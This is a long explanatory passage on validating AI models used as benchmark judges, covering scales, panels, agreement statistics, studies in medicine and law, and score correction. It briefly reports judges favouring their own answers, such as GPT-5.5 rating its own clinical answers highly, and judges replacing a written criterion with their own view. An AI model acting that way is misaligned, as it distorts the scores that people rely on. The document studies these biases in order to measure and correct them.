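AI judges are less accurate at awarding partial credit than at deciding whether an answer is right. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short science answers. It matched the human label 76% of the time when the only options were "correct" and "incorrect", but 57% of the time when there were five options, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant". More categories leave more room for error, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The most common mistake was confusing partially correct answers with correct ones.

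If a benchmark needs a scale, its range makes a modest difference. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 25 items from each of six general benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items on three scales. The researchers compared the average human and model scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher.

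| Scale | Intraclass correlation, people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement with human graders was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench and 0–100 did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same. With only 25 items per benchmark, these differences could easily be chance. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average was 0.816 for GPT-4o and only 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

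Agreement also varied widely between tasks, which the combined figures don't show. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.517 for MT-Bench's open questions, which are closer to professional work. Li and colleagues did not test yes/no verdicts or use specialists as raters, so their result can help in choosing between scales but not between a scale and yes/no criteria.

### What the judge can read

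A reference answer helps a judge that might not be able to work out the right answer, as Zheng and colleagues found in their mathematics test. But the judge may use the reference to fill gaps in the answer it is grading. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with empty or manipulative text, such as the single word "solution". Their judge rejected more than 90% of these, but in some of the remaining cases it reconstructed the correct reasoning from the reference and credited the student with it. To guard against this, builders can require the judge to quote the passage that meets the criterion and use a program to check that the quotation appears in the answer.

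The judge also needs the evidence each criterion depends on. For RuVerBench's research reports, the judge received the question and the final report but not the cited sources, so it could check whether a claim had a citation but not whether the source supported it. For coding work, it received the whole transcript, including each command and its result, because an agent's plan to run a test, or its statement that the test passed, doesn't show that the test ran or passed. Similarly, if a legal benchmark asks an agent to review a folder of contracts, a judge that receives only the final memo can't check whether a quoted clause exists.

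Judges were less accurate on transcripts than on the much shorter reports, which suggests that extra material can make grading less accurate. The two kinds of work differ in other ways too, but it is sensible to give the judge the contract that a criterion concerns without the other forty.

### Reasons before the verdict

A language model writes its output in order, so a judge's explanation can affect its verdict only if the explanation comes first. Asking for reasons first has an uncertain effect on accuracy and does not appear to reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased the bias. They also found that having the judge choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority, cut the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, more reasoning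 effort did not reduce self-preference.

Written reasons are still useful because a person can check them. Sometimes they contradict the verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) saw such contradictions so often with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark that they replaced the model with Claude Opus 4.5.

Benchmark builders also need a rule for verdicts the program can't read. Peng and colleagues marked them "met" or "not met" at random, which avoids favouring either verdict but adds noise. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats a record of such cases as one of four parts of a judge's reliability, along with valid verdicts, resistance to bias and, for panels, independent errors.

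### Wording and purpose

A judge that matches surface wording wrongly fails correct answers phrased in unexpected words. In one RuVerBench item, an answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as not met because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure. A judge can also make the opposite error and accept content that is only related to what the criterion requires. Another criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that lacked them because it contained other details of the same study.

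Benchmark builders can test for wording effects by paraphrasing an answer and grading it again. Deng and colleagues found that paraphrasing made little difference, but automatic synonym replacement reduced accuracy more than any other change they tried. Some replacements altered the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the judge's changed verdicts were justified.

A judge that applies a criterion literally can defeat its purpose. If a model only tells the tenant to see a lawyer, a literal judge will pass that evasive answer on the criterion "Makes no false statement about the law", because it contains no statements about the law. To reward accurate advice, the housing lawyers need a criterion that requires some, such as "Explains when the landlord may keep money, without misstating the law".

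Judges can also replace a criterion with their own idea of good behaviour. One RuVerBench criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user had written in English. GPT-5.4 often misread conditional criteria, treating the condition as a requirement when it had not arisen. If a criterion begins "If the answer mentions small claims court", the prompt should specify the verdict for an answer that doesn't mention it.

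Rewording the prompt can change a judge's accuracy, but an instruction that helps one judge may hurt another. Peng and colleagues told judges either to fail anything implicit or partial (the strict instruction) or to accept equivalent wording (the flexible one). On reports, neither instruction changed any judge's balanced accuracy by more than 4 points. On coding transcripts, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures come from the same small subset as the tests with several criteria per call, so a few verdicts could account for much of each change.

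### RAND's stress tests

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues released through the research organisation RAND in February 2026, automates checks like these. It uses a language model to rewrite answers whose grades are known. Some rewrites should not affect the grade, such as those that add blank lines, paraphrase the answer, or make it longer or shorter while keeping the same content. Others change the answer so that the correct verdict is reversed. The software also resubmits some answers unchanged. A person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the judge.

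Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. FORTRESS and HarmBench concern harmful requests and are mostly graded yes or no, while Persuade consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6. The figures are the share of grades that matched the expected grade, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
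|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | not reported | 48% |
| Reversed verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

The results for unchanged answers weaken Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes generally do more harm than paraphrases. On Persuade, the judges matched only 38% of the expected grades even on unchanged answers, so the low figures for layout changes can't be attributed to layout. Persuade is a harsher test because a grade of 4 instead of 5 counts as a complete miss. HarmBench was the only benchmark where all three layout changes brought the match rate clearly below the rate for unchanged answers.

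When the software rewrote FORTRESS answers to deserve the opposite verdict, the judges gave that verdict on only half of them. This result is more worrying because a judge that gives the same verdict after such a rewrite is not applying the criterion.

The tests used only about ten answers each. If a judge gets 7 out of 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. The study is therefore more useful for its method than for its ranking of judges.

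The length tests show no consistent pattern, and a match rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors favoured longer answers. A builder can test for this by padding answers without adding content, then counting how many verdicts change from not met to met and how many change the other way. This separates a judge's bias towards length from the effect Zhao and colleagues found, where longer answers scored higher under a rubric. A longer answer deserves the point if it adds the missing exception, but not if it only repeats the deadline in three ways.

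Dev and colleagues also altered 16 agent transcripts so that each broke a rule, and 16 so that each complied. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the violations, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick missed 2 each. Across all 32 transcripts, the best combination of three judges was no more accurate than the best single judge.

### Judge panels

A panel can combine verdicts by averaging or by voting. If two of three judges mark a criterion as met, averaging gives two-thirds of the credit and a majority vote gives full credit. Averaging preserves the disagreement, but an all-pass rule needs a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A panel can also require unanimity for a pass, which reduces false passes but increases false fails.

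The case for voting depends on the judges making errors independently. Suppose three judges each get 10% of verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of criteria. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10% of criteria, and the builder pays for three judges without any gain in accuracy.

Real panels fall between these extremes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

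*effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a basic reasoning task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, larger panels add very little:

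| Judges | Effective independent judges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

The limit is 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between actual and independent voting.

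*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with ten judges that compared pairs of answers. Together they provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The paper also warns against counting each vote as a separate observation. If ten judges assess 100 pairs of answers, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent will make the result look too certain, because there are still only 100 pairs.

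People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so panels may do better with clear criteria. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on transcripts, though independent errors would overlap even less. If two judges each err independently on 7% of criteria, they will both be wrong on only about 4% of the criteria that either gets wrong. By that measure, the three judges were equivalent to roughly two independent ones on reports.

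Panels are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. On Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following tasks, a vote among judges from five model families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference, though it did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges contributed more to these results than their diversity. Three good judges from different developers are therefore a better choice than nine of mixed quality, and a single judge that specialists have tested on the benchmark's own answers may be better than either panel.

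### Sending disputed verdicts to people

Builders can also use disagreement to decide which verdicts a specialist should review. Deng and colleagues had one judge grade each science answer ten times and referred the answer to a human if too few verdicts agreed. With correct/incorrect grading, a lenient threshold left 98.2% of answers to the judge, which graded 77.4% of them correctly. A strict threshold left 85.6% to the judge, which graded 81.1% of those correctly.

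By these figures, the judge was right on only about half of the additional answers sent to human review under the strict threshold, so they were worth sending. But sending them caught only about a quarter of the judge's errors. The judge made the other errors consistently, so calling it repeatedly can't expose them. A panel of judges can expose only the errors its members don't share.

Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Having a person review the other 681 items would still have left those 29 errors uncorrected. Specialists therefore need to review the disputed verdicts and a random sample of the unanimous ones.

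Some disputes between judges come from an ambiguous criterion. If judges keep disagreeing about "Advises the tenant to demand the deposit in writing" because some accept an email and others require a letter, the housing lawyers who wrote it should decide which they meant and reword it. Rewording settles the question for every answer, whereas overruling the judges case by case leaves the criterion ambiguous for the next model tested.

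## Testing the judge against specialists

A judge's results on one benchmark may not hold for another, so the builder of a new benchmark needs to compare the judge's verdicts on a sample of answers with those of specialists.

### Drawing and grading the sample

The sample should contain answers like those the benchmark will grade, from several models of different strength. If the housing lawyers check only the best model's answers, nearly all of them may meet every criterion, so the lawyers will learn little about whether the judge detects a missing exception. Suppose they check 200 verdicts and find 20 criteria that the answers don't meet. If the judge passes 2 of those 20, its false-pass rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. With 10 false passes out of 100 unmet criteria, the plausible range narrows to between 5% and 18%.

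Before the lawyers grade any answers, the builder can use the judge's provisional verdicts to find those likely to fail. The builder can draw half the sample from criteria the judge marked as met and half from those it marked as not met, then add borderline cases on which different judges gave different verdicts. This sample contains more failures than the benchmark as a whole, so the builder has to weight each group by its share of the benchmark before calculating an overall figure.

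At least two specialists should grade every item without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's verdicts or the name of the model. The person who wrote the task is a poor choice of grader, because they know what they meant even where the wording is unclear. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the task writers also graded solutions, but Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) left those grades out when they measured agreement among reviewers.

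Specialists' agreement also depends on how much text they grade at once. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians grade 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. On correctness, agreement rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for single sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement. On relevance, it fell from 0.71 to 0.32. Agreement on whether the answer communicated the risks was low either way (0.24 and 0.43). A physician can often recognize a false sentence on its own, but needs the whole answer to see that it leaves out a risk. Similarly, the housing lawyers could check "Makes no false statement about the law" sentence by sentence, but should read the whole answer before deciding whether it explains the exception.

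The physicians took almost twice as long to grade an answer sentence by sentence (460 seconds instead of 239). But ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated strongly with those based on six, so a benchmark builder on a small budget can have specialists grade fewer sentences.

Disagreement among the specialists limits how closely the judge can match them. If two lawyers disagree on 30% of verdicts for a criterion, the judge can match only one of them in those cases, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%. It makes sense to discuss those disagreements, and reword the criterion if necessary, before testing the judge.

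The builder should then compare the judge with the specialists on each criterion separately. In the tenant's rubric, a judge could agree with the lawyers 98% of the time on four criteria and 60% of the time on "Makes no false statement about the law". Its overall agreement would be 90%, even though its verdicts on the fifth criterion would be nearly worthless. If the builder rewrites the judge prompt in response, they should test the new prompt on a fresh sample, because it may work only on the items that led to the change.

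### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even when a judge doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If 95% of answers cite section 12 correctly, a judge that outputs MET for every answer will agree with the lawyers 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

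Expected agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each assigned passes and fails at random, in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The judge that always outputs MET has an observed agreement of 95% and an expected agreement of 95%, so its kappa is 0.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o answered real questions from the public. It also served as the judge, marking each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the National Fire Agency's official reply. Two of the researchers graded the answers as well.

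| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% (false pass) | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% (false fail) | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. If the judge's and specialists' verdicts were independent, both would mark an answer correct 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the time and incorrect 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6% of the time, for an expected agreement of 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

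Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, but the table shows that this judge was too strict. It failed 15% of the answers that the humans accepted (10.8 out of 72.0) and passed only 3% of those they rejected (0.9 out of 28.0). As a result, it marked 62% of the answers correct, compared with the humans' 72%. A benchmark builder can use these error rates to adjust the score.

Chae and colleagues traced many of the false fails to the official replies, which were often brief. The judge treated these replies as complete and marked down answers that gave more specific detail. The two human graders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), but they were not legal specialists. They relied on the official reply and the regulations, so the study tests whether the judge compares an answer with a reference as a careful reader would. A fire-safety lawyer might have accepted answers that differed from the official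 reply.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the judge and the humans had each marked 92% of answers correct, the same 88.3% agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.2. Kappas from benchmarks with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, and a builder should publish all four cells of the table.

Raw agreement and kappa should also be calculated on the same items. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 85% and kappa was 0.48, but the percentage leaves out ties, which probably explains part of the gap. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. With two equally common verdicts, however, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, and a judge with 85% agreement on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, had a kappa of 0.69.

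### The alternative annotator test

A builder can't tell from a kappa of 0.74 whether the judge is good enough to use. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge could replace one of the human graders. The test needs at least three human graders and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three housing lawyers have graded 100 answers on the exception criterion. The test compares how well one lawyer and the judge each agree with the other two lawyers. The two do equally well on 84 answers, the lawyer does better on 10, and the judge does better on 6. The judge is therefore at least as good as the lawyer on 90% of answers, and the lawyer is at least as good as the judge on 94%.

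The lawyer has done slightly better, but the judge can still win because the test subtracts an allowance from the lawyer's figure to reflect that a judge is far cheaper. With an allowance of 15 points, the judge has to beat 79% by a statistically significant margin. The judge trails the lawyer by 4 points, with a standard error of 4 points. This is 11 points, or 2.75 standard errors, within the allowance, so the judge wins against this lawyer. With only 20 answers in the same proportions, the result would not be statistically significant and the judge would lose.

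The builder repeats the comparison for each of the other lawyers and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if its winning rate, the share of lawyers it wins against, is at least 0.5, so two wins out of three are enough.

A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than most of the specialists, which is a weaker claim than "as good as a specialist". The result depends heavily on the size of the allowance, and a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass. Nagl and colleagues followed the test's guidelines in using 0.15 for their pool of reviewers and 0.20 when the reference was a single expert, but they wrongly described 0.20 as stricter. The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more, but that doesn't affect how much harm a wrong grade does. Calderon and colleagues themselves suggest requiring a higher winning rate where the stakes are high.

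Six models were each tested with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one of the 24 combinations passed on nine of them. This count is optimistic because a dataset counted if any one combination passed. A benchmark builder who tries many judges and reports only the one that passed has the same problem.

In the original test, the same people grade every item, but busy specialists usually divide the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method for divided grading. It repeatedly draws a random set of items, picks several human grades for each, and then replaces one of those grades with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement in the mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human groups. About 100 items are often enough. In tests on real data, language models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

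Both tests are easier to pass when specialists disagree with each other. If the verdicts of different lawyers have little in common, the judge only has to match a very poor standard. A report of a pass should always include how closely the specialists agreed with each other.

### Medicine

Medicine has the most evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared those that reported the same measure of agreement with experts.

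| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking the facts in a hospital summary, than on open-ended ones, such as grading counselling responses. The medians probably overstate how well judges perform, because researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison in which their judge did badly. Each row also includes few of the 134 studies.

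The choice of reference and statistic can greatly change how reliable a judge appears. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is lenient because when experts split on a yes/no question, either verdict matches at least one of them. Another study in the review reported a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.59 on the same data, because one rating was much more common than the rest.

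Agreement with human graders can also drop sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human graders when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers deliberately altered the concepts. A validation sample containing only ordinary, mostly correct material would not have revealed the drop.

When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, it compared the verdicts of its own judge, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. On five of the benchmark's seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. The comparison is fair because it holds the judge and the individual physician to the same standard. But it covers only these agreed criteria, which recur across many conversations, while most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation.

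*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable comparison. Six medical experts, with the official answer for reference, marked short open answers by four models as correct or incorrect. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked the same answers, and its kappa with the experts was 0.65. The experts had a kappa of 0.92 on a small set of control items that tested their consistency.

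The experts accepted 220 of 743 answers and the judge accepted 270, so the judge would have reported a score of 36% instead of the experts' 30%. These totals and the kappa imply a raw agreement of about 84%, with roughly 83 false passes and 33 false fails. In the fire-safety study, a judge with similar raw agreement was too strict, so a builder can't assume that AI judges are generally lenient or strict.

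A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The experts had often rejected answers for errors outside the main point, such as a false statement in an unnecessary sentence, or for medical terms that don't exist in Polish. The judge graded mainly on overlap with the official answer and often missed these problems. The high agreement among the experts calls for some caution, because Lasik and colleagues calculated it after removing one expert whose grades differed from the rest. They also discarded 167 annotations where an expert considered the question invalid.

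AI judges can fail even at ranking whole systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The physicians chose the better answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, without knowing which system had written which answer. The three general models then acted as judges and made the same comparisons.

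The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs. The last column converts each average tau into a number of pairs, assuming no ties.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
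| Panel of the three | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than a random ordering would on average. It rated its own answers highly, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked them last on all five qualities. This can't fully explain the result, because moving one system from last place to first reverses only three of the six pairs, which gives a tau of 0. GPT-5.5 must also have ordered other systems differently from the physicians. The judges did generally agree with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best.

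The negative tau is not robust, because tau counts every reversed pair equally, even when the two systems are nearly tied. On accuracy, for example, the physicians' net preference was −1.5 points for Claude's answers and −2.1 for Gemini's, where 0 means as many wins as losses against other systems. Ranking Gemini above Claude would hardly be a mistake. The physicians also agreed only weakly with each other. Two physicians rating the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on a five-step scale about 75% of the time, but their kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on how easy the answer was to verify.

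OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. This casts more doubt on the finding that OpenEvidence's tool was best than on the comparison with AI judges. The judges had no rubrics, so the study is evidence against asking a model which clinical answer is better, but weaker evidence about judges that apply one written criterion at a time.

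### Law

BenGER shows how hard it is to validate an AI judge when specialists disagree. In a German law exam, the candidate writes a full opinion on a set of facts, and the examiner grades the reasoning as well as the result. In an earlier study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

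For BenGER, five reviewers graded 45 solutions, and each solution received three blind reviews. People working alone wrote 15 of the solutions, people using AI wrote 15, and AI systems wrote the other 15. The reviewers and the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same 100-point rubric with a pass mark of 50. On average, the highest and lowest of the three reviews were 23.9 points apart, a gap wide enough that one reviewer could pass a solution comfortably and another could fail it.

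The judge's scores were typically 10.8 points from the reviewers' average, and its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60 with theirs. Its average score differed from the reviewers' by only a hundredth of a point because its errors in each direction cancelled out. This may be good enough if the builder only wants the average for a large set of similar solutions, but it isn't good enough for deciding whether a particular answer is sound.

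Six AI judges took the alternative annotator test. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed, each winning against three of the five reviewers. All six judges did worse on AI-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini won against none of the reviewers, and the correlation between its scores and theirs fell from 0.76 to 0.64.

This difference matters because benchmarks mostly grade answers written by AI. Validating a judge on old exam scripts or lawyers' memos may overstate how well it grades those answers. One possible explanation is that AI systems' errors are harder to see. Nagl and colleagues describe solutions that were correctly structured but argued from the wrong legal rule.

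The evidence is limited, however. The reviewers wrote only 45 blind reviews of AI-written solutions, an average of nine each, and a judge can easily fail a significance test on so little data. The passes are also uncertain, since the plausible range for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate is 0.15 to 0.95. The fall in correlation is consistent with the test results, but it is based on the same few solutions.

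The judges agreed much more on the ranking of the 12 AI systems than on individual grades. When the other five judges regraded the solutions, each one's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but the judges could share a preference that lawyers do not have.

### Across professions

ProfBench, the benchmark of finance, consulting, physics and chemistry tasks, tests judges on individual criteria. The specialist who wrote each rubric also marked three models' answers against it. Two other specialists from the same field then regraded 1,127 of these verdicts, and agreement was very high (kappa 0.91). Wang and colleagues compared the verdicts of more than 40 judge configurations with those of the specialists.

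Accuracy here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't score well just by giving the more common verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 79.2%. The judge and the specialists marked nearly the same share of criteria as met. When those shares are equal, kappa is twice the macro-F1 minus 1, which gives about 0.58 here.

The results varied widely by field. Gemini scored 87.3% in physics, 82.6% in consulting, 71.9% in finance and 70.2% in chemistry. None of the dozens of judges scored above 70.2% in chemistry, even though GPT-5 reached 90.2% in physics. This shared limit may come from the criteria or the specialists' labels. For instance, the chemistry criteria might depend on information in the task, which the judges did not receive. A builder who saw only the overall score would not know to check for such problems.

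The final scores were nevertheless close to the specialists'. GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that Wang and colleagues chose as judge, scored each of the three tested models within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the score based on human verdicts. As in BenGER, false passes and false fails largely cancelled out. They may not do so for a new model whose answers have different faults.

Three of these studies allow a rough comparison between the judge's agreement with human graders and the graders' agreement with each other.

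| Study | Kappa among human graders | Kappa between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, fire-safety law | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Lasik and colleagues, medical exams | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues, four professions | 0.91 | about 0.58 |

The figures in each row come from different samples and slightly different versions of kappa, and newer judges may do better. But the gap is large in all three cases, even though they involved clear yes/no decisions that people hardly ever disagreed on. Those decisions should have been the easiest for a judge to match.

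The judge looks closer to human level on tasks where people disagree more. In GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI released in 2025, experts choose the better of two pieces of work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance alone would produce a good part of both figures, so the 5-point gap matters more than it sounds.

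### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 as judge three times, and its macro-F1 was only about 76%, although it varied by no more than 0.2 points between runs.

Norman and colleagues report a more extreme case. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strong position bias, was the most consistent of the 16 judges they tested for consistency. But on JudgeBench, its kappa with the correct labels was 0.29, the third lowest of 21 judges.

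A judge's performance on one benchmark also did not reliably predict its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences as labels, but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers.

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, alongside raw agreement.
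2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure any preference for a position.
3. Run the judge at least three times, with its random variation turned down and no stored responses.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If its consistency is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The list is a sensible minimum for general use, but it suits judges that compare two answers. A judge that applies one criterion to one answer can't be tested by swapping the order of the answers, so the builder needs other tests for bias, such as the rewritten answers in RAND's software. The list also doesn't require specialists to grade answers to the builder's own tasks, so a judge could pass all five checks and still accept a false statement about the Tenancy Act every time.

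### When specialists disagree

All these comparisons treat the specialists' verdict as correct, but specialists sometimes disagree only because one of them was tired or overlooked a sentence. Suppose each specialist gives the right verdict 95% of the time and their errors are independent. Two specialists will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of verdicts, and even a perfect judge will agree with a single specialist only 95% of the time. A judge that is right 92% of the time will appear to be right about 88% of the time, because some of its correct verdicts will be marked wrong when the specialist is mistaken.

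More graders reduce this problem. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three specialists is right 99.3% of the time, so a judge's measured accuracy will be close to its true accuracy. Discussion can also help if the specialists first record their own verdicts and then re-examine only the items they disagree on. Neither method corrects an error that all the specialists share, such as relying on an outdated version of the Tenancy Act, so the builder should have someone check a sample of the judge's supposed errors against the sources.

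Other disagreements are real differences of professional opinion, and a majority vote hides them. Two lawyers might pass an answer that mentions the list of damage but not the 30-day limit, while a third fails it. The majority verdict is "met", but a judge that also fails the answer has not made the same kind of mistake as one that invents a statute. If the lawyers can't agree on clearer wording, the builder can leave the criterion out of the main score or record that two-thirds of the specialists considered it met.

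Nagl and colleagues take the second approach further and treat a grade as a range of plausible expert assessments. If reviewers' scores for a solution run from 36 to 60 and average 48, a score of 55 from the judge is not wrong just because it differs from the average. This is fairer to the judge, but it limits what the benchmark can show. With a pass mark of 50, the solution would pass with one reviewer and fail with another, and improving the judge cannot make it a clear pass. A model's pass rate on such material partly reflects who set the standard, so the publisher should report the share of answers on which the specialists were divided.

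## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Once specialists have graded a sample, the builder knows how often the judge makes each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of answers the specialists marked correct that the judge passes, and the rest are false fails. Specificity is the share of answers they marked wrong that the judge fails, and the rest are false passes. The builder can use these two rates to estimate the score that specialists would have given to all the answers. The correction can't remove the specialists' own mistakes, because it treats their grades as the truth.

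### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The answers a judge passes are a mixture of correct answers and wrong ones that it let through:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

*observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)*

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

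*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed using it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

In the fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968, and it passed 62.1% of the answers. The corrected rate is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 72.0%. This necessarily matches the human graders' figure, because the error rates were calculated from the same answers. The formula is useful when no human has graded the answers. If the judge passed 70% of another model's answers, the estimate would be 0.668 / 0.818, or about 82%.

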